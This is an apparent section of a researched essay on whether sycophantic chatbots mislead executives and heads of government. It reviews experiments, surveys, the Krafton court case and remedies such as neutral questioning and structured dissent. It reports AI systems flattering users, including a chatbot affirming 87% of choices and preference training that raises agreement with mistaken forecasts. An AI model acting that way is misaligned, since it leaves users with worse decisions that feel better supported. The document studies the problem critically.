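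Changing the other invented numbers shows what the claims about being swayed and being caught would add:

| Who decides | Tipped the wrong way | Errors nobody catches | At stake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | 10% | 50% | $2,000 | $100 |
| Executive, same odds | 10% | 50% | $200 million | $10 million |
| Executive who is twice as easily swayed | 20% | 50% | $200 million | $20 million |
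| Executive with a watchful board | 10% | 10% | $200 million | $2 million |

The executive's average loss would fall to $100 only if uncaught errors spoiled no more than one in two million of her decisions. No realistic difference in character or supervision could offset such unequal stakes. The claim that powerful people's errors cost more is therefore nearly true by definition, while the other two claims are about the quality of decisions and could turn out to be false.

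Good advice is also more valuable when the stakes are high. If an ordinary chatbot reduced the executive's errors as it did in some of the 30 decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, she would gain far more than the shop owner would.

Dollar losses are an imperfect measure of harm. Shareholders can absorb a loss of $200 million more easily than some shop owners can absorb one of $2,000. There are also many more shop owners than executives of large companies. If 100,000 shop owners lose $100 each, the total is $10 million.

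### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

The experiment by Parra-Moyano and colleagues is relevant to whether AI sways leaders because its nearly 300 participants were managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants looked at a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to discuss the forecast in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to one another. Everyone then made a second forecast.

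The people who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, and those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts turned out less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' second forecasts turned out more accurate.

ChatGPT's poor result depended on how Nvidia's shares did in one month, because hundreds of people's predictions were all tested against that single outcome. Suppose both groups had started with an average forecast of $130, which is an invented figure. The ChatGPT users would have ended at $135.11 and the other group at $127.80, so any price above about $131.46 would have been closer to the ChatGPT users' average. If Nvidia had had a better month, the same conversations might have led to an article saying that AI improves executives' forecasts.

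The researchers also counted how many forecasts included decimals, which they took as a sign of overconfidence. A forecast of $141.37, for example, counted as more confident than one of $140. Decimals became more common after people consulted ChatGPT and less common after they talked to peers. But a person can copy an exact figure from a chatbot without becoming any surer of it, and a group that has to compromise may well settle on a round number.

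Nobody in the experiment made a second forecast without advice, so it can't show how much forecasts would have changed anyway. The researchers also didn't measure sycophancy. They suggest that ChatGPT projected Nvidia's past rise into the future, that its detailed answers impressed the executives, and that it lacked the unease people feel when looking at a very steep chart. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no current market data. A chatbot with these faults could mislead executives without flattering them.

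A sycophantic chatbot should make optimists more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic, while one that extrapolates from past prices should raise everybody's forecast. The average changes can't distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers could use the same data to compare people who started above the average with those who started below it.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues think people toned down extreme forecasts to avoid looking naive in front of their peers. Fear of embarrassment keeps many employees quiet about bad news, but here it may have made people more cautious. The difference may be that nobody in these groups had a strategy to defend or a boss to please.

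### Experience, education and a strategy problem

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment that did include people without AI. In December 2024 they asked 976 managers in the United States and Britain to plan a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. Each participant wrote a plan of at least 250 words, estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it from one to seven.

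Participants then revised their plans. The researchers had randomly assigned them to work alone, use GPT-4o or use Aristotle, a system built for strategy. Aristotle also ran on GPT-4o but sent each request to one of two specialised assistants, one for generating plans and one for explaining and improving them. Both chat windows were labelled Aristotle, so participants couldn't tell which system they were using. Two experts rated the original and revised plans without knowing each participant's group.

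The table gives the changes compared with people who worked alone. Experienced managers are those with at least ten years in management.

| Participants | AI system | Own estimate of success | Experts' estimate of success | Experts' quality rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (976) | GPT-4o | +1.7 points | +6.2 points | +0.26 |
| Everyone (976) | Aristotle | +3.3 points | −0.9 points | −0.03 |
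| Experienced managers (184) | GPT-4o | +0.8 points | +6.2 points | +0.20 |
| Experienced managers (184) | Aristotle | +4.0 points | +5.2 points | +0.42 |
| People with PhDs (113) | GPT-4o | +4.7 points | +15.9 points | +0.55 |
| People with PhDs (113) | Aristotle | +8.4 points | +5.0 points | +0.16 |

Across all participants, GPT-4o users became slightly more optimistic, but the experts' opinion of their plans rose by more, so the extra optimism was justified if the experts were right. Aristotle's users became more optimistic without writing better plans, as research on flattered executives would predict, although nobody had designed Aristotle to flatter.

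Experienced managers did better with Aristotle. Experts rated their plans 0.42 points higher, a gain that was only just statistically significant (p = .046). Their confidence also rose by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 among all Aristotle users. That confidence was not obviously excessive, because their plans had improved too. However, the paper's summary says they improved "without confidence inflation", which could give the impression that their confidence stayed the same.

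The finding about highly educated managers also needs qualifying. People with PhDs who used Aristotle raised their estimates of success by 8.4 points, though their plans did not clearly improve. But their confidence ratings did not rise. PhDs who used plain GPT-4o wrote plans that the experts thought much more likely to succeed, so the problem seems to have been specific to PhDs using Aristotle.

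Camuffo and colleagues offer some possible reasons. Of the PhDs who used Aristotle, 64% asked it only one question, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o, so many may have handed over the task and accepted the result. Experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine their work. Aristotle also talked about causes and hypotheses, as researchers do, and this familiar language may have made PhDs feel that the system had confirmed their thinking. That would be close to sycophancy, but the experiment did not measure it.

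These results make it harder to argue that senior people are especially vulnerable. Senior people usually have long experience, and the experienced managers were the ones who gained something from Aristotle besides optimism. They also showed no sign of relying on AI more readily than others, as their self-reported tendency to do so rose by 0.32 points after they used GPT-4o, compared with 0.42 among less experienced managers. Unlike long experience, a PhD is not a sign of seniority, since many junior analysts have one and many chief executives don't.

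But the study measured experience, which is not the same as power. Someone who has supervised four people for 12 years would count as experienced, while a founder who took over a large company at 30 might not. The participants also had no history with the food-waste problem, whereas the retail executive has spent three years defending her strategy.

Another doubt is whether all the participants were really managers. Camuffo and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues warn in *Firm Data on AI* (2026) that paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives can attract many impostors, as many as 80% according to one earlier study. The share is probably much lower for ordinary managers, who are easier to find. Camuffo and colleagues excluded 373 people, many of them for inconsistent answers, but that check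 would not catch someone who lied consistently about being a manager.

The overall benefit of GPT-4o may not be very robust. Camuffo and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that neither kind of AI improved the quality of plans overall, so the result may depend on how the researchers rated or analysed the plans. The subgroup results are even less robust because each compares only a few dozen people per system.

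### A trial with a real acquisition

A later trial of Aristotle uses a decision much closer to those chief executives make. Its organisers planned to recruit at least 400 experienced managers from medical-technology and biotechnology companies between late April and the end of May 2026. Using web search alone or with either ChatGPT or Aristotle, the managers would evaluate a real acquisition and decide whether to go ahead. They would also say how much they would pay and how likely the purchase was to succeed.

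The trial will compare those probabilities with what happens, using the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. A manager who gives a purchase an 80% chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. For a forecast of 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The score therefore penalises unjustified confidence directly, unlike the count of decimals in the Nvidia experiment or the experts' ratings of food-waste plans.

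The main accuracy result won't be available before the last quarter of 2028, because it depends on whether the acquired business meets seven objectives over three years. All seven concern the same business, so if the acquisition goes well, whichever system made managers more optimistic will probably look more accurate. The Nvidia experiment has the same weakness. The trial also has no comparison group without management experience, so it can't show whether managers are more vulnerable than other people.

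### How much executives use AI

A chatbot can do expensive damage only if leaders consult it about expensive decisions. The best evidence on how often they use AI comes from *Firm Data on AI*, for which Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two-thirds used AI in a typical working week, and chief executives were more likely to use it than finance chiefs. Average use was only an hour and a half a week, and a quarter reported no use, according to an earlier abstract of the paper.

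Executives presumably spend some of that hour and a half on emails and summaries, so they probably spend less time than this discussing strategy with AI. But time is a poor guide to influence, since the retail executive could ask whether to close 200 shops and read the answer in two minutes.

Surveys by companies that sell AI suggest much greater dependence. *CEOs are turning to AI for business advice* (Lazarus, 2025) reports a survey by the software company SAP in which 44% of executives deferred to AI's reasoning over their own insights and 38% trusted it to make business decisions for them. Lazarus says the 74% who had more confidence in AI were comparing it with colleagues or friends, while LaMontagne says family and friends. Lazarus's version makes the figure more worrying, since colleagues are the people who might object to a bad strategy.

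SAP has an interest in showing that executives trust AI, and the article doesn't say how many executives answered or how SAP found them. "Defer to" could also mean anything from accepting an AI's sales forecast to closing a factory on its advice. SAP's own chief AI officer for North America told Lazarus that most leaders keep a human involved in key strategic decisions. By contrast, central banks and a university recruited the executives for the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. In the American and British parts, staff confirmed respondents' positions, and respondents were not paid.

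In *AI for CEOs*, an article from the consultancy BCG, Barton, Bedard and colleagues (2026) reviewed public statements by or about 15 well-known chief executives. Some had asked AI to act as a devil's advocate or to point out risks that their human advisers might be too polite to mention. That would help the retail executive, whose directors keep their doubts to themselves. But leaders chose to make these accounts public, and one who used a chatbot mainly for reassurance would be unlikely to announce it. Barton and colleagues also warn that sycophantic AI can "make validation feel like evidence".

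### Presidents and prime ministers

Some heads of government also consult chatbots, though the public knows about this mostly from interviews and leaks. In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he used AI tools "quite often" for a second opinion. According to Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, his questions included what other countries or people had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite", which invites disagreement if a leader really asks it.

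In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a political dispute. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that opposition politicians criticised him and his office said he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to make government decisions. Donald Trump has said he uses AI but declined to say how.

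*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Time* report that gives the most detailed account of a leader asking a chatbot about strategy. According to the report, Trump spent hours in December 2025 asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was there said Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said he thought afterward that Grok was ingenious.

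The account does not show that Grok flattered Trump or that its answer influenced the decision. Grok seems to have been right about the celebrations, but one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be right. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be a good forecaster, right 80% of the time, or a poor one, right 50% of the time. After one correct prediction, the probability that it is a good one rises only from 50% to about 62%, so a leader who now treats it as ingenious is overestimating what he has learned. The question was also narrow, since people may celebrate even if the country is unstable a year later.

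Democratic lawmakers have questioned Trump's reported reliance on a chatbot in foreign policy, warning that its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, is more concerned that AI will return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". This application of the sycophancy argument to presidents is plausible, but these cases don't test it, because nobody has published enough of a leader's conversations to show whether the chatbot agreed more than it should have.

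### Who catches a leader's errors

A large company employs many people whose job includes finding mistakes, so the retail executive should have an advantage over the shop owner. She loses that advantage if her employees keep quiet or never learn what the chatbot told her. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2026) argues that the more powerful and important a person's decisions are, the more they need a network that holds power to account. Bryson also thinks leaders should say where their information comes from so that others can check it.

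Lee published Gemini's answer, which let his opponents examine it but also gave them something to attack. Other leaders may conclude that it is safer to keep their chatbot conversations private, which would make errors harder to catch.

A dispute at the South Korean games publisher Krafton shows how a bad plan can get past people who might have stopped it. The court record is more complicated than Thomson Reuters' description of a leader who looked for AI that agreed with him. According to the judge's opinion in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton had bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if its revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's leaders in control and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for cause.

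By May 2025, Krafton's main forecast was that it would owe another $191.8 million. A senior colleague warned the chief executive, Changhan Kim, that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also said the payment would be difficult to cancel.

Kim carried on despite hearing the objection from both a person and a chatbot. He formed a task force at ChatGPT's suggestion. He later asked it what to do if negotiations with the studio failed, and it produced a strategy that included taking control of the studio's publishing rights. Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month and dismissed the three leaders in July. In March 2026, the court ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and ordered it to reinstate the studio's chief executive.

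The case is weak evidence of flattery, because ChatGPT's first answer was unwelcome. Kim admitted deleting some of the relevant conversations, including that one, so nobody can check how he phrased his questions. But the case suggests that a chatbot can do harm by helping a user who goes ahead despite its objection. Someone without power could have asked ChatGPT for the same plan, but would not have had a legal department and a head of strategy to carry it out. The error came to light about nine months after Kim first asked, because the other side could afford to sue.

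One case can't show how often powerful people's errors go uncaught. The experiments can't either, because nobody reviewed the participants' final forecasts or plans before those counted. A study would have to follow decisions through an organisation and record who saw the AI's advice, who objected and what changed.

### Does existing flattery protect leaders?

Camuffo's experiment does not support the objection that a chatbot can add little to the confidence of people whose colleagues already flatter them. Experienced managers' confidence rose by 0.23 points with GPT-4o and 0.39 with Aristotle, compared with 0.21 and 0.23 among all participants. If years in management had left people no room to become more confident, the managers' confidence should have risen less. But the researchers did not ask how much praise participants received at work. People who manage small teams may not receive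 much, so the objection could still be right about chief executives.

None of these studies directly compares how AI advice affects people with high and low power. See and colleagues compared people who felt powerful with people who did not, but the advice in their experiments came from humans. If feeling powerful also led people to give AI advice less weight, power could offer some protection against bad advice. Suppose a chatbot's estimate of the number of profitable shops is wrong, and is 10 higher than the user's. A user who gives it a weight of .19, as the powerful group did in the coin experiment, would move their estimate 1.9 shops in the wrong direction, while a user who gives it a weight of .28 would move theirs 2.8.

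That measure does not work when a chatbot agrees with the user. If the executive says 16 and the chatbot agrees, the distance between her answer and the advice is zero, so the weight is undefined. Agreement might still make her surer of 16 or persuade her not to call the finance director, so researchers would have to measure those effects separately.

They would also need to know how leaders and other people perform without a chatbot. Suppose leaders' forecasts are wrong by 6 points on average without a chatbot and 12 with an agreeable one, while other people's are wrong by 14 and 15. A study that looked only at chatbot users would conclude that leaders were safer, because 12 is less than 15. But the chatbot has done them more harm:

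extra harm to leaders = (12 − 6) − (15 − 14) = 5 points

Even in a study with all four groups, an apparent effect of power could have another cause, because leaders tend to be older and more experienced than other people, and many are better educated. In Camuffo's experiment, Aristotle improved experienced managers' plans but mostly made people with PhDs more optimistic, so a study of leaders could get either result depending on whom it recruited.

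## Whether AI replaces human objection, and what restores it

An agreeable chatbot can mislead the retail executive without isolating her. She can still find out what it left out if she keeps asking her finance director and listening to him.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that he would spot a serious flaw in her plan 60% of the time, and the chatbot would spot it 40% of the time, independently of him. If she asks both, she hears about the flaw 76% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.6). If she asks only the chatbot, that falls to 40%. A chatbot that spotted the flaw 70% of the time would be a better sole adviser than he is, but asking both would still be best, at 88%. He may know things about the company that no chatbot does.

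### A stranger or a chatbot

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI advisers. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others chatted with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

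People rated the chatbot more rational, convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. On a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, the chatbot averaged 5.6 and the humans 4.4. The "prefer" in the article's title refers to these ratings, since nobody chose between the two.

| | No advice | Human adviser | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £30.40 | £28.30 | £25.80 |
| Average confidence in the decision | 78.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
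| Adviser affirmed the person's choice | – | 47% | 87% |
| Adviser openly challenged it | – | 3% | 0% |

The differences in donations and confidence could be due to chance. If advice had no effect, a gap as large as the £4.60 between chatbot users and people who decided alone would appear about 11% of the time. A larger experiment might find a modest effect.

The human advisers agreed less often than the chatbot did, but they hardly ever objected either. About half took no clear side. They were strangers with nothing at stake, and they wrote 65 words on average, compared with the chatbot's 525. Someone who replaces an adviser like that with a chatbot loses very little criticism.

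The chatbot also seems to have adjusted its recommendations to the person it was advising. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

Participants who found their adviser more agreeable also tended to find it less manipulative, whether it was a human or a chatbot (correlations of about −.4). Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, although the researchers had told everyone the truth. The main results were the same among those who believed it.

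### Asking fewer people

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using AI for a task makes people less likely to ask a colleague about it. In the study, 248 American office workers each read ten short scenarios in which a worker had done a task, with AI in some and without it in others. They then rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

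Using AI lowered these ratings by an average of 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41), then for getting feedback on work (0.26). The drops for finding information and seeking reassurance were smaller and could be due to chance. The drop in seeking feedback is the most worrying for the retail executive, since reassurance from colleagues would not correct a bad plan.

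It made no detectable difference whether the AI had helped with the task or done all of it. One participant said they would still value a colleague's help but would "need it less".

These are intentions about imaginary tasks, so they may not match what people do. Chow and colleagues also recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it. They report that managers' relationships with colleagues were less vulnerable than other workers', but only 21 participants were managers. The comparison also left out the scenarios without AI, so managers may simply be more willing to ask for help, whether or not they have AI.

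Evidence from longer use is mixed. In the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with other people, but they were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7).

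Another experiment by the same team suggests how someone could get less advice from other people while seeing them just as often. After discussing a personal problem with a sycophantic chatbot, participants felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough, and they expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. Both effects were small (0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations). A shop owner who felt this way might have dinner with his spouse as often as before without bringing up his lease.

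In *Tailored to you* (2026), after a week of asking a chatbot for advice, people were more comfortable asking it than asking friends, experts or acquaintances. Comfort with human advisers declined among users of an ordinary version and a version with memory, but not among users of a version personalised through a survey. Some of the displacement of human advice may therefore be avoidable.

People also don't always lose out when AI replaces human advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that chatbots can give better advice about well-being than online communities. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of strangers on a forum may be better off, at least if they keep asking the people who know them.

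A leader can also lose objections if her staff stop volunteering them. Staff might challenge a plan less when AI helped write it, because it looks thorough, or more, because criticising a chatbot's work is safer than criticising hers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested a related situation in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, adding AI to groups with senior and junior members. But the AI argued against the seniors' view instead of helping them write a plan, so the results can't show which reaction is more common.

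### What works on human leaders

In the survey by Park and colleagues, chief executives who sought more strategic advice from people who were not their friends, or from people with different backgrounds, changed strategy more. The test statistics were 2.56 and 2.78, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. This fits the earlier finding that executives who rely on friends tend to keep failing strategies.

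But the effects were small. The published estimates imply that an extra standard deviation of either kind of advice was associated with about a tenth of a standard deviation more strategic change. Park and colleagues included these measures only as controls, to isolate the effect of flattery. An executive who already wants to change course may seek out unfamiliar advisers, in which case the advice did not cause the change.

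An acquaintance in another industry brings assumptions from outside the retail executive's own field. A chatbot that remembers her opinions may start from her assumptions, which would make it a poor substitute even though it has broad knowledge and is not her friend.

Companies can also assign people to disagree. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with consensus-seeking. Groups that used either method produced better assumptions and recommendations, although the consensus groups were more satisfied.

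Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, attributed the benefit of structured disagreement to better use of members' abilities. Groups that used it did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Studies conflict on whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. The 1986 study found that dialectical inquiry was better at bringing out assumptions. But Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found in 25 groups that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions and took longer.

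Assigned critics are less effective than people who really disagree. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups came up with more and better solutions in response to authentic dissent than to a devil's advocate. This was true even when the group knew that the devil's advocate personally held the assigned opinion, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect.

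*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes a similar experiment in which participants considered the compensation in a legal case and read arguments they thought came from other people. One supposed group member argued for a much higher sum, either because he believed it was right or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases. Nemeth and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, devil's advocacy seemed mainly to make people think of more support for their original view.

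Charlan Nemeth's explanation is that you can't argue with someone who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist). The research on strategy groups does not contradict this, because it compared assigned dissent with consensus. Pretended disagreement can be better than none and still worse than real disagreement.

### Asking without giving the answer away

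The simplest remedy for a user is to ask a neutral question before stating a view, since questions produce much less sycophancy than assertions. Dubois and colleagues also tested whether software could do this for the user. In one version, the model turned the user's assertion into a question and then answered it. In another, a separate model rewrote the assertion, so the answering model received only the question.

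Their estimates imply that telling a model not to be sycophantic cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 46%. Having the model rewrite the assertion cut them by about 62%, and having a separate model rewrite it cut them by about 81%. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut them by only about 21%.

A lower sycophancy score does not guarantee a better decision. The researchers had no correct answers to compare against, so they could not test whether rewriting the question made the advice more accurate. A rewritten question also contains only the facts the user chose to include.

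Suppose the retail executive wants to buy a luxury chain and writes to a model, "I'm convinced that buying this chain for $400 million will complete our move upmarket. How should I present it to the board?" The model could answer her question well without discussing whether she should buy the chain.

She could instead start a new conversation with memory off and write, "A retailer has moved upmarket for three years, and sales have fallen every year. It could buy a luxury chain for $400 million, open luxury shops itself, return to the discount market or wait a year. What would have to be true for each option to be best, and what evidence would count against it?"

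A good answer would work out what the purchase has to achieve. Suppose investors value the chain at $300 million, so she would be paying a premium of $100 million. Combining the companies would cost another $20 million. If the merger works, it will produce savings worth $150 million, and if it fails, it will produce none. To break even, she needs

chance of success × $150 million = $100 million + $20 million

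so the chance of success must be at least 80%. The answer should compare that number with how often similar mergers have delivered the savings their buyers expected, and admit it if the evidence is thin. It should also treat three years of falling sales as evidence against the strategy that the purchase would extend, and make the best case for the alternatives.

Her shop managers know some of what she needs to know, so the answer should tell her what to ask them, for example whether customers are returning the expensive goods. It should also suggest a result that would show the purchase was failing, such as luxury sales still falling after 18 months. If she commits to that test before she buys, she will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

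The 80% figure does not depend on how she words the question, so a good answer to her first prompt would also include it, before any advice about the presentation. She can check the chatbot by giving it the same facts with both wordings. If its recommendation changes, the cause is either her wording or chance variation between answers.

She could also ask for the case against the purchase, which is the closest equivalent of a devil's advocate. But a chatbot can produce five objections to any plan, good or bad, so getting five doesn't help her judge this one. She has to check whether any of them changes the 80%, or her chance of reaching it.

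### AI devil's advocates in groups

An executive who consults a chatbot alone can ignore its objections without anyone knowing. Researchers have therefore tried putting AI critics into group discussions. Lee and colleagues had 24 groups of four people make business decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. Three members of each group played seniors, and their instructions steered them towards a safe option. The fourth played a junior, and was steered towards a more ambitious one.

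In one version, the AI regularly posted counterarguments to the majority's view. Juniors rated the overall experience 4.9, compared with 3.8 without AI. Some said they felt less alone, as did a junior in a similar experiment (*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, 2025).

In another version, juniors could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The feature was meant to protect them, but their rating of the experience fell to 2.9, and they felt less safe expressing disagreement. They had to watch the seniors dismiss their opinions as a machine's. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

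The groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Three of the four members had instructions favouring that option, so it would usually have won a fair vote too. Even so, the AI seems to have improved how juniors felt more than what groups decided.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on a task with a correct answer. In the study, 138 groups of three strangers had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so they needed to share what they knew. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate (32.6%). With an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), both when it wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately.

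The facilitator did not know the candidates' ratings, so it could not have revealed the answer. It played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, but it also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak. The experiment can't show which of these helped.

Part of the gain may have come from more agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. They also sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate. Groups whose facilitator wrote to everyone did share more private facts about the right candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7 without AI), but the increase in groups whose facilitator wrote to members privately could be due to chance.

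No one in these groups was in charge or had spent three years defending a candidate. AI facilitation may help people who have not yet pooled what they know, but do less for juniors whose seniors have already heard their opinion and disagree with it. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. If this is right, the retail executive's directors would benefit if the facilitator got them to admit their doubts to one another, but doing so might not change her mind.

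### When the user doesn't ask

A chatbot that criticises a plan on request is playing a role, so Nemeth's research suggests that it will influence people less than a colleague who means the criticism. The senior who ignored the AI fits that prediction. But some objections are just as valid when the critic is insincere, such as a correct calculation that the purchase needs an 80% chance of success to break even. Sincerity may matter more for stimulating people's own ideas, which is what Nemeth and colleagues measured.

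Asking a neutral question also avoids some of the problem with assigning a devil's advocate, because the user hasn't told the model which side to argue. The model may still infer what the user wants to hear.

People who never ask for criticism are harder to help. An executive who is sure of her strategy has little reason to ask for the case against it, and many users prefer a sycophantic chatbot when they can choose. LaMontagne notes that some AI companies now offer personality settings. Those settings would help a user who knows she needs criticism, but the person who needs it most may pick the most supportive one. Even someone who hears an objection can ignore it, as Krafton's chief executive did.

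Remedies that don't depend on the user's humility therefore look more promising. A company could have its assistant automatically turn users' assertions into questions, as Dubois and colleagues did. The retail executive's board could ask to see her prompts along with the chatbot's answers, or have a director ask a chatbot about the same decision in his own words. Either would show the board whether her wording had produced the recommendation.

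Making AI use visible may also bring colleagues back into the discussion. In Chow and colleagues' scenarios, people who used AI in a workspace their colleagues could see were more willing to ask those colleagues for help than people who used it privately, by 0.31 points on the five-point scale. Participants said a colleague would already know the background and could see they had tried to solve the problem themselves. These colleagues were of equal rank, however, and a store manager who can read the chief executive's conversations may still be afraid to comment on them.

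Developers can train models to agree less, but they must be careful what they penalise. In the earlier example of preference training, agreement with the shop owner's mistaken forecast rose from 30% to 73% (with β at 5) because agreeing answers scored 0.36 higher. If the developer subtracted 0.36 from the score of every agreeing answer, agreement would stay at 30%. Subtracting 0.5 would reduce it to about 18%.

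The penalty would also make the model less likely to agree with a correct forecast. To avoid that, the developer would have to penalise only agreement with mistakes, which requires knowing which claims are mistaken. That is feasible if the shop owner has added up his costs wrongly, but much harder if he has misjudged how many customers will come to the new street.
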